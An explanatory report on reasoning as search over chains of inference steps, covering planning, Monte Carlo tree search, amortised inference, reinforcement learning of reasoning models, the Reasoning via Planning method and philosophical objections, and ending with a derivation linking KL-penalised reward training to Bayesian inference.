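# Reasoning as planning in knowledge space: how reinforcement learning can amortise planning and inference

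## Planning, inference and amortisation: the concepts needed

In artificial intelligence, planning is the task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. A route finder plans when it works out which roads to take, and a chess program plans when it compares lines of play. One proposal treats reasoning as a similar kind of search, in which someone starts with a question and some facts and moves towards an answer by small steps, picking the useful steps out of many useless ones. On this view, methods built for planning should also work for reasoning.

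In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. Since late 2024, AI companies have used it on a large scale to train language models, which are programs that predict text, to write out long reasoning before they answer. One possible explanation of why this helps is that training does much of the search for good steps in advance, so the trained model can find them almost directly. Stating this explanation precisely requires ideas from planning, statistics and language-model training, which use some of the same terms with different meanings.

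### A route-finding problem

A walker in a small town wants to get from home to the station. Roads lead from home to the bridge, the market and the park. One road runs from the bridge straight to the station. Another runs from the market to the church, and a third runs from the church to the station. The park is a dead end. The walker may turn back along any road.

Researchers usually write such problems as a Markov decision process, which *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) defines as a tuple $\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, p, r, \gamma\rangle$. Here the set of states $\mathcal{S}$ is the six places, and the set of actions $\mathcal{A}$ is the roads. The transition function $p$ gives the probability of each next state after an action. In this town, taking a road always leads to the place at its other end, so the probabilities are all 0 or 1. The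 reward function $r$ expresses the goal: it is 1 for the step that reaches the station and 0 for every other step. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on the path that led there.

A policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function of a policy gives the discounted reward that the walker can expect from a state $s$ by following it:

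$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over everything left to chance. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bridge has a value of 1 for a walker who goes straight on to the station. Home has a value of 0.9 via the bridge, 0.81 via the market, and 0.729 after a detour into the park. For a walker who picks a road at random at every junction, home has a value of only about 0.55. Discounting therefore favours short routes, though often only slightly. In an example from Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with $\gamma = 0.99$, reaching a goal in 15 steps has a value of 0.86, and reaching it in 17 steps has a value of 0.84.

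The best achievable values, written $V^*$, satisfy Bellman's equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \big( R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V^*(s')] \big)$$

$R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $s'$ is the state that follows. The value of $s$ is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of $s'$, when the agent takes the action that maximises this sum. With a complete model of the environment, a planner can compute these values by working backwards from the goal.

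### Searching with a model, or acting without one

A map is a model in the planning sense because it predicts what each action will lead to. Model-based methods start with a model or learn one, then use it to compare possible futures. Model-free methods do without one. A walker without a map could wander the town for weeks, strengthen whatever habits tended to end at the station, and finish with a fixed response for each junction. That set of responses is a policy, and the walker can follow it without thinking ahead. If the bridge closes, a walker with a map can cross that road off and find the market route at once, while the walker without one keeps heading for the bridge until more experience corrects the habit. Model-free methods may also need a great many interactions with the world before they find a good policy, as *Reinforcement Learning* notes.

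For six places a planner can check everything. In Go, a position offers roughly 180 moves, so looking just four moves ahead already means about a billion sequences. Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, copes by sampling. It lifted Go programs from the level of an average amateur to that of an advanced one, according to Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, a survey of the method. The search keeps a growing tree of states and repeats four steps:

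1. Selection. Start at the present state and follow branches already in the tree, favouring those with good results so far and those that the search has rarely tried.
2. Expansion. On reaching the edge of the tree, add a new state.
3. Simulation. Play on from there, in the simplest version with random moves, to get a rough estimate of how good the new state is.
4. Backpropagation. Carry the result back up the path and update the visit count and average result of every state on it.

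A common selection rule picks the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + C\sqrt{\ln N(s)/N(s,a)}$. Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of action $a$ in state $s$ so far, $N(s)$ counts visits to the state, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search has tried that action there, and the constant $C$ sets how strongly the rule favours rarely tried actions. The search spends more and more of its effort on promising actions but eventually retries neglected ones. It can stop at any time and return the action with the best average. The states need not be places or board positions, and *Monte Carlo Tableau Proof Search* (2016) uses the same steps, with simulation before expansion, to look for logical proofs.

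### Three meanings of "inference"

In logic, inference means drawing a conclusion. For example, given that all whales are mammals and that this animal is a whale, we can infer that it is a mammal. Below, an "inference step" is a single move that adds a conclusion like this one, a recalled fact or a subgoal to what a reasoner has available.

In statistics, inference means computing how likely hidden things are given what someone has observed. This report always calls it "probabilistic inference". Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, define an inference algorithm as any function that takes such a query and returns the conditional probability distribution. Their experiments used a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. The general at the top defects with probability 0.5. Every other officer defects with probability 0.7 if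 the immediate superior has defected and 0.3 if the superior is loyal. If one officer directly under the general has defected, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the general has too is $0.5 \times 0.7 / (0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3) = 0.7$. A second defector at the same level would raise it to about 0.84.

Engineers also use "inference" to mean running a trained model. In *RL for LLMs*, a Stanford lecture, the OpenAI researcher Brown describes reasoning models as scaling "inference", meaning that they do more computing each time somebody asks them something. This report calls the period when a trained model is running "run time". All three senses of "inference" can apply at once, as when a network carries out probabilistic inference at run time to choose an inference step. Much of the confusion in this area comes from sentences in which the word could have any of the three meanings.

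### Amortisation

Amortising a cost means spreading it out, as a firm spreads the price of a machine over the years it will run. Computation can be spread over many problems in a similar way. Suppose a route finder gives directions to everyone in a town every day. If it searches the map afresh for each request, which is direct computation, it repeats nearly the same work thousands of times. Its owner could instead amortise the work by solving a large batch of requests once and training a neural network on the solutions. The network could then answer new requests, including some that differ a little from any in the batch.

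The term comes from probabilistic inference. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) argued that people and robots face many similar problems, so they can do part of the work in advance for many problems at once. A year later, Gershman and Goodman credited that paper with the idea and criticised most algorithms for probabilistic inference as "memoryless", because answering the same question twice takes them as much computation as answering two different questions. They then tested whether people reuse earlier answers. Half of 146 participants answered an easy question before a harder one that contained it, and the other half answered it afterwards. Answers to the easy question predicted answers to the harder one only when the easy one came first (a correlation of 0.28, against −0.11 in the other group). In a second experiment, people also responded faster in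 that order. The effects are modest. This kind of reuse is also simpler than what a network does, because it amounts to looking up a stored result, whereas a network has to answer problems that nobody has solved for it.

*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives the general form of amortisation. Each problem has a context $x$, and its solution $y^*(x)$ is the $y$ that minimises an objective $f(y;x)$. Amortisation trains a function $\hat y_\theta(x)$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, to predict the solution rather than running a solver for each new $x$. Amos calls a model fully amortised if it does not use $f$ once trained, and semi-amortised if it still does, usually to improve a first guess over several rounds. In one image-modelling example, a trained network solved a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while a solver took 8 seconds to reach the same quality.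 Amos reports a 25,000-fold speed-up (the rounded timings give 20,000).

That comparison leaves out the time spent on training. If training had taken a day of computing, the network would have had to process about 10,800 such batches to save as much time as its training took. Amortisation is therefore useful when there are many similar problems to solve, and makes little sense for a one-off problem.

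Amortisation can also reduce accuracy. The network's prediction is usually somewhat worse than what a solver would have reached, a difference that Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018) call the amortization gap in *Iterative Amortized Inference*. A network trained on one range of problems may also do badly outside it. In the essay *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, Beren Millidge writes that tree search can play chess with only the rules and a very large amount of computing, while a purely learned player would have to see millions of games.

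*Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge et al., 2020) sorts reinforcement-learning algorithms by whether they optimise afresh for each situation or learn a function that covers all of them. Most planners belong to the first group and most model-free policies to the second. This correspondence is loose because a network can also learn to output a whole plan, and many of the best systems combine the two approaches. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, for example, used learned networks to suggest moves and judge positions inside a tree search.

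In a comment on *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, a reader applies the contrast to language models. One way to get a good answer is to generate many, score them all and keep the best, which takes a lot of computation for every question. Another is to train the model with those scores as rewards until a single attempt is usually good.

### How a base model becomes a reasoning model

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It often answers hard questions better if it first writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. It is an open question whether those steps are the reasoning the model actually follows. Reasoning models learn to write long chains of thought through further training, usually by reinforcement learning.

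The simplest training loop has three steps. The model writes several chains of thought for the same question, each ending in an answer. A verifier, often a short program, checks the answers. An update then makes the rewarded chains more likely. In a toy example from Lambert's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, the model works through the primes below 20 to find their sum, and the verifier gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is 77. The verifier checks only the final answer, so a chain with a mistake in the middle still gets the full reward if it ends in 77.

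The update belongs to the family of policy gradients:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big(R_i - \bar R\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid x)$$

The symbols are these:

- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and the arrow means that the value on the right replaces them.
- $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the change.
- $x$ is the question, and $G$ is how many attempts the model makes at it.
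- $z_i$ is the full text of attempt $i$, chain of thought and answer together.
- $R_i$ is the verifier's reward for that attempt, 1 or 0, and $\bar R$ is the average reward over all $G$ attempts.
- $\pi_\theta(z_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, as policy, writes exactly that text in response to $x$.
- $\nabla_\theta \log$ of that probability is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the text likelier.

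DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, made 16 attempts per question in training. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average reward $\bar R$ is 0.25, so each right attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The formula applies that weight to every token of the attempt, including tokens in steps that didn't help. Helpful steps appear more often in rewarded attempts, so over many questions they become more likely. The process is noisy, and subtracting the average reward is a standard way to reduce the noise.

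If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every $R_i$ equals $\bar R$ and the model learns nothing from the question. Lambert reports that developers often discard such groups, or choose questions in advance that the model gets right about 20 to 80 per cent of the time. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes. This may explain why, as Lambert reports, it only became practical with models from about 2024 onwards.

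Amortisation normally reduces the computation needed at run time, but reasoning models have increased it. Brown says that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and a later system that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. If training has amortised a search here, it has amortised the choice of steps, and the model still has to write those steps out.

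### Pass@k

Because these models answer at random to some degree, a single score can mislead. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. To estimate it for one problem, an evaluator samples $n$ answers, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, counts the $c$ correct ones, and computes

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. With 10 answers of which 2 are correct, pass@1 is 0.2. There are 252 ways to draw five answers, and in 56 of them all five are wrong, so pass@5 is $1 - 56/252$, or about 0.78. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

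The choice of $k$ can change which of two models scores higher. For example, one model might get 2 of 10 answers right on every problem in a test, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The second model scores higher on pass@1, by 50 per cent to 20, but the first scores higher on pass@5, by 78 per cent to 50.

A high pass@k is also of limited use unless someone can recognise the correct answer among the $k$ samples. Without a verifier, people often take the most frequent answer. Brown reports that this raised the score of Minerva, Google's language model for mathematics, from 33.6 to 50.3 per cent on the MATH benchmark, though the gains levelled off before 100 samples.

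## Reasoning defined as search over chains of inference

A baker makes 40 rolls, gives away 4 and sells the rest in bags of 6, at £3 a bag. How much money does the baker take? A solver can subtract 4 from 40 to get 36 rolls, divide by 6 to get 6 bags, and multiply by 3 to get £18. The question does not list these steps. There are 36 ways to start by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two of its four numbers, and most are useless (40 ÷ 3, for example). There are 194,400 ways to do three calculations in a row if each can use earlier results. The proposal is that reasoning is the search for a good route through possibilities like these.

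### The definition and its match with planning

A knowledge state is everything that a reasoner has available at one moment: the premises, any recalled facts and the conclusions so far. Write $K_0$ for the state at the start. From a state $K$ the reasoner can take any inference step in some set $A(K)$. Taking the step $a$ leads to a new state $T(K,a)$, which is usually the old state with one item added. An answer test $g(K)$ equals 1 if the state contains an acceptable answer to the question, and 0 otherwise. A chain is a sequence of inference steps in which each step starts from the state that the previous one produced:

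$$K_t = T(K_{t-1}, a_t), \qquad a_t \in A(K_{t-1}), \qquad t = 1, \dots, n$$

The chain solves the problem if $g(K_n) = 1$. Under this definition, reasoning is choosing inference steps to produce such a chain. The possible knowledge states and the steps that link them form the knowledge space, which the reasoner searches much as a route finder searches a map.

| Planning | Reasoning | The baker's problem |
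|---|---|---|
| State of the world | Knowledge state | The numbers known so far and what each one counts |
| Action | Inference step | 40 − 4 = 36 rolls to sell |
| Transition function | What a step adds to the knowledge state | The 36 joins the known numbers |
| Goal | Answer test | Is there a figure for the money, and is it right? |
| Plan | Chain | Subtract, divide, multiply |
| Policy | Rule for choosing the next inference step | Work out first how many rolls are for sale |

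*PRIMA* (Lyu, Liu and Chen, 2022) follows this match almost literally. One of its tasks is to find which points in a network of coloured points have a red neighbour. The state is the set of facts about the network so far, such as which points are red and which pairs are linked. An action switches on some of the system's logical operators, and a module called the Reasoner applies them to produce the next state. The policy is a second module, the Planner, which learns by reinforcement learning. Its reward is the accuracy of the final answer minus a small penalty for every operator it switches on, so training favours short chains.

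### An example with eight stages

Suppose a problem takes eight steps, and at each step the reasoner has five options, only one of which is right. There are $5^8 = 390{,}625$ possible chains, and only one works. If a policy picks the right option with probability $p$ at every step, it produces the correct chain with probability $p^8$ and needs $1/p^8$ tries on average.

| Chance of picking the right step | Chance of a correct chain | Average number of tries |
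|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (random choice) | 0.0003 per cent | 390,625 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 per cent | about 60 |
| 0.9 | 43 per cent | about 2.3 |

Raising the probability that each step is right from 0.6 to 0.9 multiplies it by only 1.5, but makes the whole chain about 26 times as likely to be right. If training can improve the policy that much, every later problem needs much less search.

Repeated tries help only if the reasoner can recognise the chain that worked. Even then, a policy at 0.6 that gets 60 tries still fails more than a third of the time. A test that worked at every step would be far more useful than one that worked only at the end, because a reasoner who could tell at once whether a step was right would need at most 40 single-step attempts, even without a policy.

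In real problems, several chains may work, some stages are harder than others, and a reasoner who notices a mistake can go back and fix it. We therefore can't use the example to predict any model's score, but it shows why small improvements in choosing steps could matter so much on long problems.

### Where the match with planning fails

Drawing a conclusion, unlike walking down a road, changes nothing outside the reasoner. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) separates external actions, such as opening a door, from internal ones, and calls internal actions that may help an agent choose better "computations". *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of search methods for language models, notes that a language model's environment is the text so far. Adding a given step to a given text always produces the same new text, so the only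 randomness is in the model's choice of step.

A reasoner can also abandon a line of thought and go back to an earlier state, whereas a walker who has entered a dead end has to walk out again. But the reasoner still loses the time it spent. In *Thinking = Inference + Search + Inference*, a chapter by the computer scientist Robert Kowalski, a robot on Mars meets an enemy and has no time to compare routes back to its ship, so it has to move to some nearby place in the right direction and think again from there. The contrast is also weaker when a reasoner uses tools. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a paper about agents that operate graphical interfaces, notes that a single tool call may both return information and carry out actions on the screen, and therefore counts the two separately. An agent that submits a form to see what happens may be unable to undo it.

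A more serious difference is that inference steps can be invalid. A walker can't take a road that doesn't exist, but a reasoner can draw a conclusion that doesn't follow, and later steps may build on it. In the baker's problem, someone might multiply the 6 rolls in a bag by the £3 price and also get 18. The step makes no sense, but the result would pass any test based only on the final number. Lawrence and Maasch, in *What is reasoning?*, separate the validity of a reasoning process from its success in reaching a goal. They call a step valid if it comes from applying a rule that the reasoner holds, and sound if the premises are also true. A definition of good reasoning would need some condition like this in addition to the answer test.

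Finally, a route finder is given the station's location, while someone working out how much the baker took doesn't know in advance that the answer is 18. In Plato's *Meno*, this is the puzzle of how you can look for something when you don't know what it is. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, answered it in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976). They said that stating a problem means giving a test for solutions and a way to generate candidates, and that you can have a test without knowing anything that passes it.

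The methods a reasoner can use depend partly on whether it knows the conclusion in advance. Someone proving a given theorem does, and can work backwards from it. Lyu and colleagues made their system work forwards because it does not have the conclusion in advance. Many subjects also lack a reliable test, and Wei and colleagues conclude that tree search is most effective where one exists, as in mathematics and programming.

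### How the idea developed

In *The Logic Theory Machine*, Newell and Simon (1956) described the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in symbolic logic. It contained the rudiments of best-first search, which continues from whichever state looks nearest to the goal. In their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture*, they generalised from such programs to the hypothesis that people and computers solve problems by "generating and progressively modifying symbol structures" until they produce a solution. These structures belong to a "problem space", which corresponds to the knowledge space here. Newell and Simon presented the hypothesis as an empirical generalisation that they could not prove, and conceded that few programs yet performed at an expert level.

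If thinking is a series of steps, one can ask what each step is worth. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, applied this question to the board game Othello. Their program soundly beat alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines of play which cannot affect the choice of move, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same formula to judge a position, so the advantage must have come from better choices about which positions to examine.

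*Learning to select computations* (2017) formulates the theory as a Markov decision process. The states are the reasoner's beliefs, and the actions are computations that update them, plus a special action that ends deliberation and acts on the current belief. The value of a computation is how much it is expected to improve the decision, minus its cost. Suppose that option A is certainly worth 5, while B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 8. Without further computation, A is the better choice. A computation that revealed B's value would let the reasoner choose B if it is worth 8 and A otherwise, for an average of 6.5. This is 1.5 more than choosing A immediately, so the computation is worth doing if its cost is less than 1.5.

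Under the plain search definition, a reasoner has no reason to stop before it passes the answer test. This theory provides one, and it also applies to language models. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes a training reward from De Sabbata and colleagues that weighs the usefulness of a chain of thought against its length. Models trained with this reward wrote substantially less on easier problems.

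Kowalski quotes similar language from the psychologist Jonathan Baron, who writes in his textbook *Thinking and Deciding* (1994) that "thinking consists of search and inference". In Baron's example, a student searches for possible courses and then infers what each would involve. Search and inference are separate steps here, so Baron does not claim that inference is itself a kind of search.

Kowalski comes closer to that claim in *Thinking = Inference + Search + Inference*. A traveller going from Wimbledon to the French Riviera needs either a direct connection or an intermediate place and a way to make each half of the journey. Reasoning backwards from the goal, the traveller finds no direct connection and has Nice, Paris and Heathrow to try as intermediate places. The traveller knows of no connections through Paris or Heathrow. Nice works, and repeating the procedure gives a route through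 Clapham Junction and Gatwick. Each step applies a logical rule backwards, from a conclusion to its conditions, so the traveller plans the journey and reasons logically in one procedure.

In *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, Yoshua Bengio and his student Hu take up the same theme for neural networks under the heading "Reasoning = Knowledge + Inference". They use "inference" to mean probabilistic inference, which they describe as finding the most probable solutions given a question and some knowledge. Each solution has a probability instead of passing or failing a test, so several different solutions can score well. There are usually far too many candidates to check, so they propose building each one in steps from a small set of options, as one might assemble a molecule an atom at a time.

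Bengio and Hu also propose to amortise the search, and compare this to a scientist who becomes much faster at answering hard questions over two decades of practice. The knowledge would stay in a separate, compact model. They note that Go has only a few rules, but playing it at champion level takes a very large network. Current language models use one network for both the knowledge and the search, which they regard as a weakness.

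### Reasoning via Planning

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, turned the match with planning into a method for language models, called Reasoning via Planning. It uses the same model in two roles. As an agent, the model proposes the next step, and as a "world model" it predicts the state that the step would lead to. The two roles differ only in their prompts, and the method involves no training. States, steps and rewards depend on the kind of problem:

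| Problem | State | Step | Reward for a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: rearrange stacks of blocks | Where each block is | Move a block | How probable the model finds the move, plus how many of the goal's conditions now hold |
| GSM8K: school word problems | Values worked out so far | Ask a subquestion | How helpful the model rates the subquestion, combined with how far its sampled answers agree |
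| PrOntoQA: true-or-false logic puzzles | The fact in focus | Choose a rule to apply | Whether the model judges the step correct |

In the baker's problem, the model might propose the subquestion "How many rolls are left to sell?" and then answer it several times. If nearly all the answers were 36, the agreement would raise the reward, and the next state would include 36.

Monte Carlo tree search organises these steps. To expand the tree, the model proposes several steps from the selected state and predicts where each would lead. At each stage of the simulation, it generates several candidate steps and keeps the one with the highest reward, calculated without the parts of the reward that take a lot of computation. After a set number of rounds, usually 10 or 20, the search returns the best chain.

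Hao and colleagues tested the method mainly with LLaMA-33B, an openly available model. On Blocksworld they compared it with ordinary chains of thought, grouping the problems by the smallest number of moves that solves them:

| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, any of 10 chains correct | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, one chain of thought | 50% | 63% | 40% |
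| LLaMA-33B, Reasoning via Planning, 20 rounds | 100% | 88% | 42% |

A six-move problem can have as many as $5^6 = 15{,}625$ possible plans, so succeeding 42 per cent of the time after 20 rounds is impressive. Hao and colleagues report that the smaller model beat GPT-4 by 33 per cent in relative terms. Nearly all of that lead comes from the shorter problems, since the two models are almost level at six moves. Unlike the ordinary chains of thought, the search also considered only legal moves and used a reward that counted how many of the goal's conditions each move had met. The results therefore measure the combined value of search and this extra information.

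The gains were smaller where such help was unavailable. On GSM8K, one ordinary chain of thought solved 29.4 per cent of problems, and Reasoning via Planning solved 48.6 per cent with 10 rounds of search. Taking the most frequent answer from 10 ordinary chains solved 46.8 per cent, probably with less computation, because each round of search involves many proposals and repeated answers. Combining the answers from all 10 rounds raised Reasoning via Planning's score to 51.6 per cent.

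On PrOntoQA, the method raised the share of correct answers from 87.8 to 94.2 per cent and of fully correct proofs from 64.8 to 78.8 per cent. With either method, the model often reached the right answer through a faulty proof, the same problem as multiplying 6 by 3 in the bakery example.

Reasoning via Planning now belongs to a large family of methods. In some later methods that Wei and colleagues describe, each state is a complete solution and each step rewrites it. When methods in this family run on a trained model, they are direct computation, because the rewards guide the search on one problem but, unlike rewards in reinforcement learning, don't change the model's parameters.

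### Narrowing a problem until little search is left

One objection is that people don't reason like this even in chess, the standard example of search. The essay *Reasoning is not search* describes an online game its author played. The author was behind and short of time, but was attacking the white king. White was about to block the attack with a bishop. Moving a rook at once would open a line for the attack, but most rook moves let White's queen give check first and the bishop block afterwards. Three rook moves avoided this, and the author chose one that sacrificed the rook. A few moves later, only one rook move could stop White's queen from supporting a defence on a particular square.

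At each point the author worked out what the next move had to achieve and then looked for a move that achieved it. The author hardly compared long lines of play. A commenter replied that alpha-beta search also examines few moves if it tries good ones first. The author answered that people use structure specific to the problem, which may be new to them, and that chess programs still search orders of magnitude more than people do.

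In the *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture*, Newell and Simon discuss the equation $AX + B = CX + D$. A competent solver subtracts $CX$ from both sides, subtracts $B$, and divides by $A - C$. Newell and Simon call this search even though the solver makes no wrong turns, because the solver generates one expression after another and compares each with the form of a solution. They also say that chess grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, and that a master may rely on about 50,000 stored patterns. In their view, the amount of search does not measure intelligence, since someone who knows enough can go almost straight to the goal.

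This reply seems right, though limited. "The rook has to move now" is a conclusion that rules out many later steps once the player has drawn it. Practice may also have taught the player which constraints to look for, as one would expect if learning amortises search. The essay is more convincing against its main target, the hope that adding tree search to language models would let them reason as people do.

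Another of Newell and Simon's examples is harder to fit to the definition. A chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed has 62 squares, and the problem is to decide whether 31 dominoes can cover them. Trying every arrangement would take far too long. But the two missing squares have the same colour, and every domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board. Newell and Simon suggest that whoever sees this has replaced a search through arrangements with a search through ways of representing the problem. They admit that hardly anyone had studied how that second search works. The formal definition takes the available steps $A(K)$ as given, but in a case like this, most of the difficulty is in finding the right set of steps.

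### Must a reasoner take the premises to support the conclusion?

Some philosophers hold that inferring takes more than adding a conclusion. The logician Gottlob Frege defined inferring as making a judgement because one is aware of other truths that justify it. In *What Reasoning Might Be*, Valaris defends a version that the philosopher Paul Boghossian calls the "taking condition". To infer a conclusion from some premises, a person must take the premises to support it and believe it partly for that reason. The condition allows for bad inferences, because the premises may be false or may not actually support the conclusion.

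The definition is meant to exclude cases like reading a face, where people often see that someone is upset without knowing how they can tell. Valaris does not call this an unconscious inference, though some psychologists do. We criticise people for hasty or biased inferences because inferring is something they do. Misreading a face, by contrast, is more like falling for an optical illusion.

The search definition has no such requirement. If a program writes "36 rolls are left" only because similar words tend to follow similar questions, it has still taken an inference step under that definition. Lawrence and Maasch use the term "reasoning zombie" for a system that behaves like a reasoner but lacks the internal mechanisms that would make its steps valid. They require a reasoner to apply rules exactly, which differs from Frege's requirement because a simple proof-checking program could do so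 without taking one claim to support another.

Reasoning via Planning partly meets the taking condition. For some problems it prompts the model to say whether a step is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as a reward, so a kind of judgement about the step affects whether the search keeps it. Valaris would want more, because a person can be rational or irrational in taking premises to support a conclusion. In one of Valaris's examples, Tom believes that certain spots on a face are a demon's mark and mean that death is near. He sees them on Bob, who is dying of a disease that causes such spots. Tom's conclusion that Bob will die soon is true and the spots are a reliable sign, but his belief is unjustified because his reason for trusting them is irrational. It is unclear what it would mean for a probability inside a language model to be irrational in this way.

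The condition also leads to an infinite regress. Suppose that taking premises to support a conclusion means accepting a rule: anyone entitled to believe "p" and "if p then q" is entitled to believe "q". To conclude that Socrates is mortal, a thinker has to apply this rule to Socrates. But applying it is another inference of the same form, which needs the rule again. Boghossian responds by treating rule-following as a basic mental capacity that we can't analyse further. Valaris drops the rules and describes reasoning as ruling out ways the world might be.

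On both accounts, a reasoner must at some point be able to make a step without first inferring that the step is good. The search definition starts from steps a reasoner can make, so it does no worse than these accounts on this point. But it only describes how a reasoner finds a conclusion. It can help explain why a trained model solves more problems, but it leaves open whether the model believes its conclusions for good reasons.

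### Is the definition too broad?

A calculator doing long division and a program sorting a list both pass through intermediate results on the way to an answer. We can describe both in terms of states, steps and a test, so it is fair to ask whether the definition excludes anything.

Sources disagree about which processes count as reasoning. According to the *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture*, a system shows intelligence in its search only if the solutions follow some pattern, the system can detect that pattern, and what it detects affects what it tries next, so blind trial and error would not qualify. Lawrence and Maasch allow a reasoner to choose its rules at random as long as it applies them exactly. Under their definition, blind trial and error could be reasoning, but an inspired guess could not. Kowalski describes the Mars robot's hurried retreat as thinking without search, which implies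 that not all thinking fits the definition of reasoning as search.

On its own, the definition is so broad that even recalling a fact could count as a one-step chain. It becomes more informative when combined with testable claims. If a model's success depends on how well it chooses among alternative steps, better choices should help far more on long problems than on short ones, as they do in the eight-stage example. If the model uses its intermediate conclusions, changing one of them should change what follows. Bengio and Hu add that a model trained on varied problems should be able to recombine familiar steps to reach solutions it has never seen, which a model that had only memorised answers could not do. The calculator uses its intermediate results, but better choices could not improve its long division because it has no alternatives to choose among.

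## The theory: how reward training amortises search over chains

As the eight-stage problem showed, a good policy saves an enormous amount of search. One way to find such a policy is to reward a model for correct answers. In an idealised version of this training, the best policy is the base model's distribution over chains, updated by Bayes' rule given that the answer is correct.

### Correct answers as evidence about a hidden chain

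A base model receives a question $x$ and writes a chain $z$ that ends in an answer. Let $p(z\mid x)$ be the probability that it writes exactly that chain. An observer who can't see the chain learns only that the verifier accepted the answer. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each chain the model might have written:

$$p(z\mid x,\text{correct})=\frac{p(z\mid x)\;p(\text{correct}\mid x,z)}{p(\text{correct}\mid x)}$$

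This is the same calculation that gave the probability of the general's defection, with chains in place of loyalties. If the verifier makes no mistakes, $p(\text{correct}\mid x,z)$ is 1 for a chain with the right answer and 0 for any other. The rule then removes the chains with wrong answers and scales up the rest so their probabilities sum to 1. Statisticians call the revised distribution a posterior.

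We can sample from this posterior without training by letting the base model write chains until one passes the verifier. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this filtering and group it with other methods that leave the model unchanged and do the extra work at run time. This report calls it direct computation. A base model that succeeds 15 per cent of the time needs between six and seven tries on average, and must repeat the search for every new question. Amortising the search means training a policy $\pi$ whose first chain is already a sample from the posterior.

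A common training objective does this almost exactly. It rewards correct answers but charges the policy for moving away from the base model:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\big[r(x,z)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(z\mid x)}{p(z\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they move apart, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalises it. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026), the objective came from control theory, and researchers began using it for language models in 2019. The algorithm that trained DeepSeek-R1 also uses this objective, though some developers have since argued for dropping the divergence term.

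To find the best policy, write $r$ as $\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$ and collect everything inside one logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(z\mid x)}{p(z\mid x)\,e^{r(x,z)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to 1. Let $Z$ be its sum over all chains, and divide by it:

$$p_\beta(z\mid x)=\frac{p(z\mid x)\,e^{r(x,z)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_\beta)$$

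The term $\beta\log Z$ is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $p_\beta$. So $p_\beta$ is the only optimal policy, and maximising reward under the penalty is equivalent to matching $p_\beta$.

The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ replaces $p(\text{correct}\mid x,z)$ in Bayes' rule. With a reward of 1 or 0 and $\beta=0.5$, the best policy is the posterior for a hypothetical verifier that passes all right answers and about 13.5 per cent of wrong ones ($e^{-2}$). As $\beta$ falls, the verifier becomes stricter, and $p_\beta$ approaches the filtered base model. Korbak and colleagues conclude that training with this objective is variational inference, a standard technique for approximating a distribution that can't be sampled from directly with the closest available one that is easy to sample from.

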